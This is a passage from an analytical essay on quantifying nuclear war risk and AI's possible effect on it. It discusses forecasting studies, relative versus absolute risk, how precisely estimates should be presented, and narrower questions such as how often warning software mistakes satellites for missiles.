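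The Carnegie Endowment still recommends forecasting, arguing that participants already disagreed before they wrote down their forecasts. In discussion, they said that escalation was very hard to predict, and only their numerical estimates showed how sure each of them was about the route it would take. Leaders already use such probabilities. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated in late 2022 that there was a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops in Kherson. The resulting fear seems to have prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Hellman likewise considers a reasonable model a much better guide to nuclear strategy than a guess or a gut reaction.

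Some decisions also depend on comparing probabilities. Baum and colleagues give the example of keeping nuclear forces on high alert, which is supposed to deter an attack but makes an accidental launch more likely. Choosing an alert level sensibly requires some idea of which danger is larger.

Relative figures may hold up better than absolute ones. The National Academies committee concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers and easier to explain. The Carnegie Endowment study offers some support, since participants who disagreed widely about the chance of nuclear war agreed much more about which steps it would be most valuable to make less likely, mainly the last three on the ladder. Part of that agreement comes from how the study measured value, because making a late step less likely helps in almost every route to a strike on the United States. The ranking was also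 of limited practical use, because participants often struggled to suggest how to make those steps less likely.

Stating AI's effect as a relative risk would also let analysts avoid settling the baseline, but only if AI multiplies every kind of risk by the same factor. The comparison of false-alarm baselines above shows that it may not.

How analysts present an estimate affects whether it does harm. The Carnegie Endowment advises forecasters to give one significant figure, or only the nearest order of magnitude, and to report their uncertainty prominently. Guest's 30% is about as precise as that advice allows, but it lacks a range. Multiplying it out gives 1.35 percentage points for weaker second-strike forces, but the last two digits are useful only for checking the arithmetic.

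The National Academies committee thought that narrower questions might be more valuable to decision-makers than the overall risk. Its examples included whether a command system's communications work as intended and how often a detector gives false positives. Engineers could answer similar questions about AI, such as how often warning software mistakes a satellite for a missile. The answers would improve the estimate for false alarms, and perhaps settle whether AI's effect there is positive or negative. They would help much less in judging how a frightened government would behave in a crisis, which is the judgment that affects the total most.
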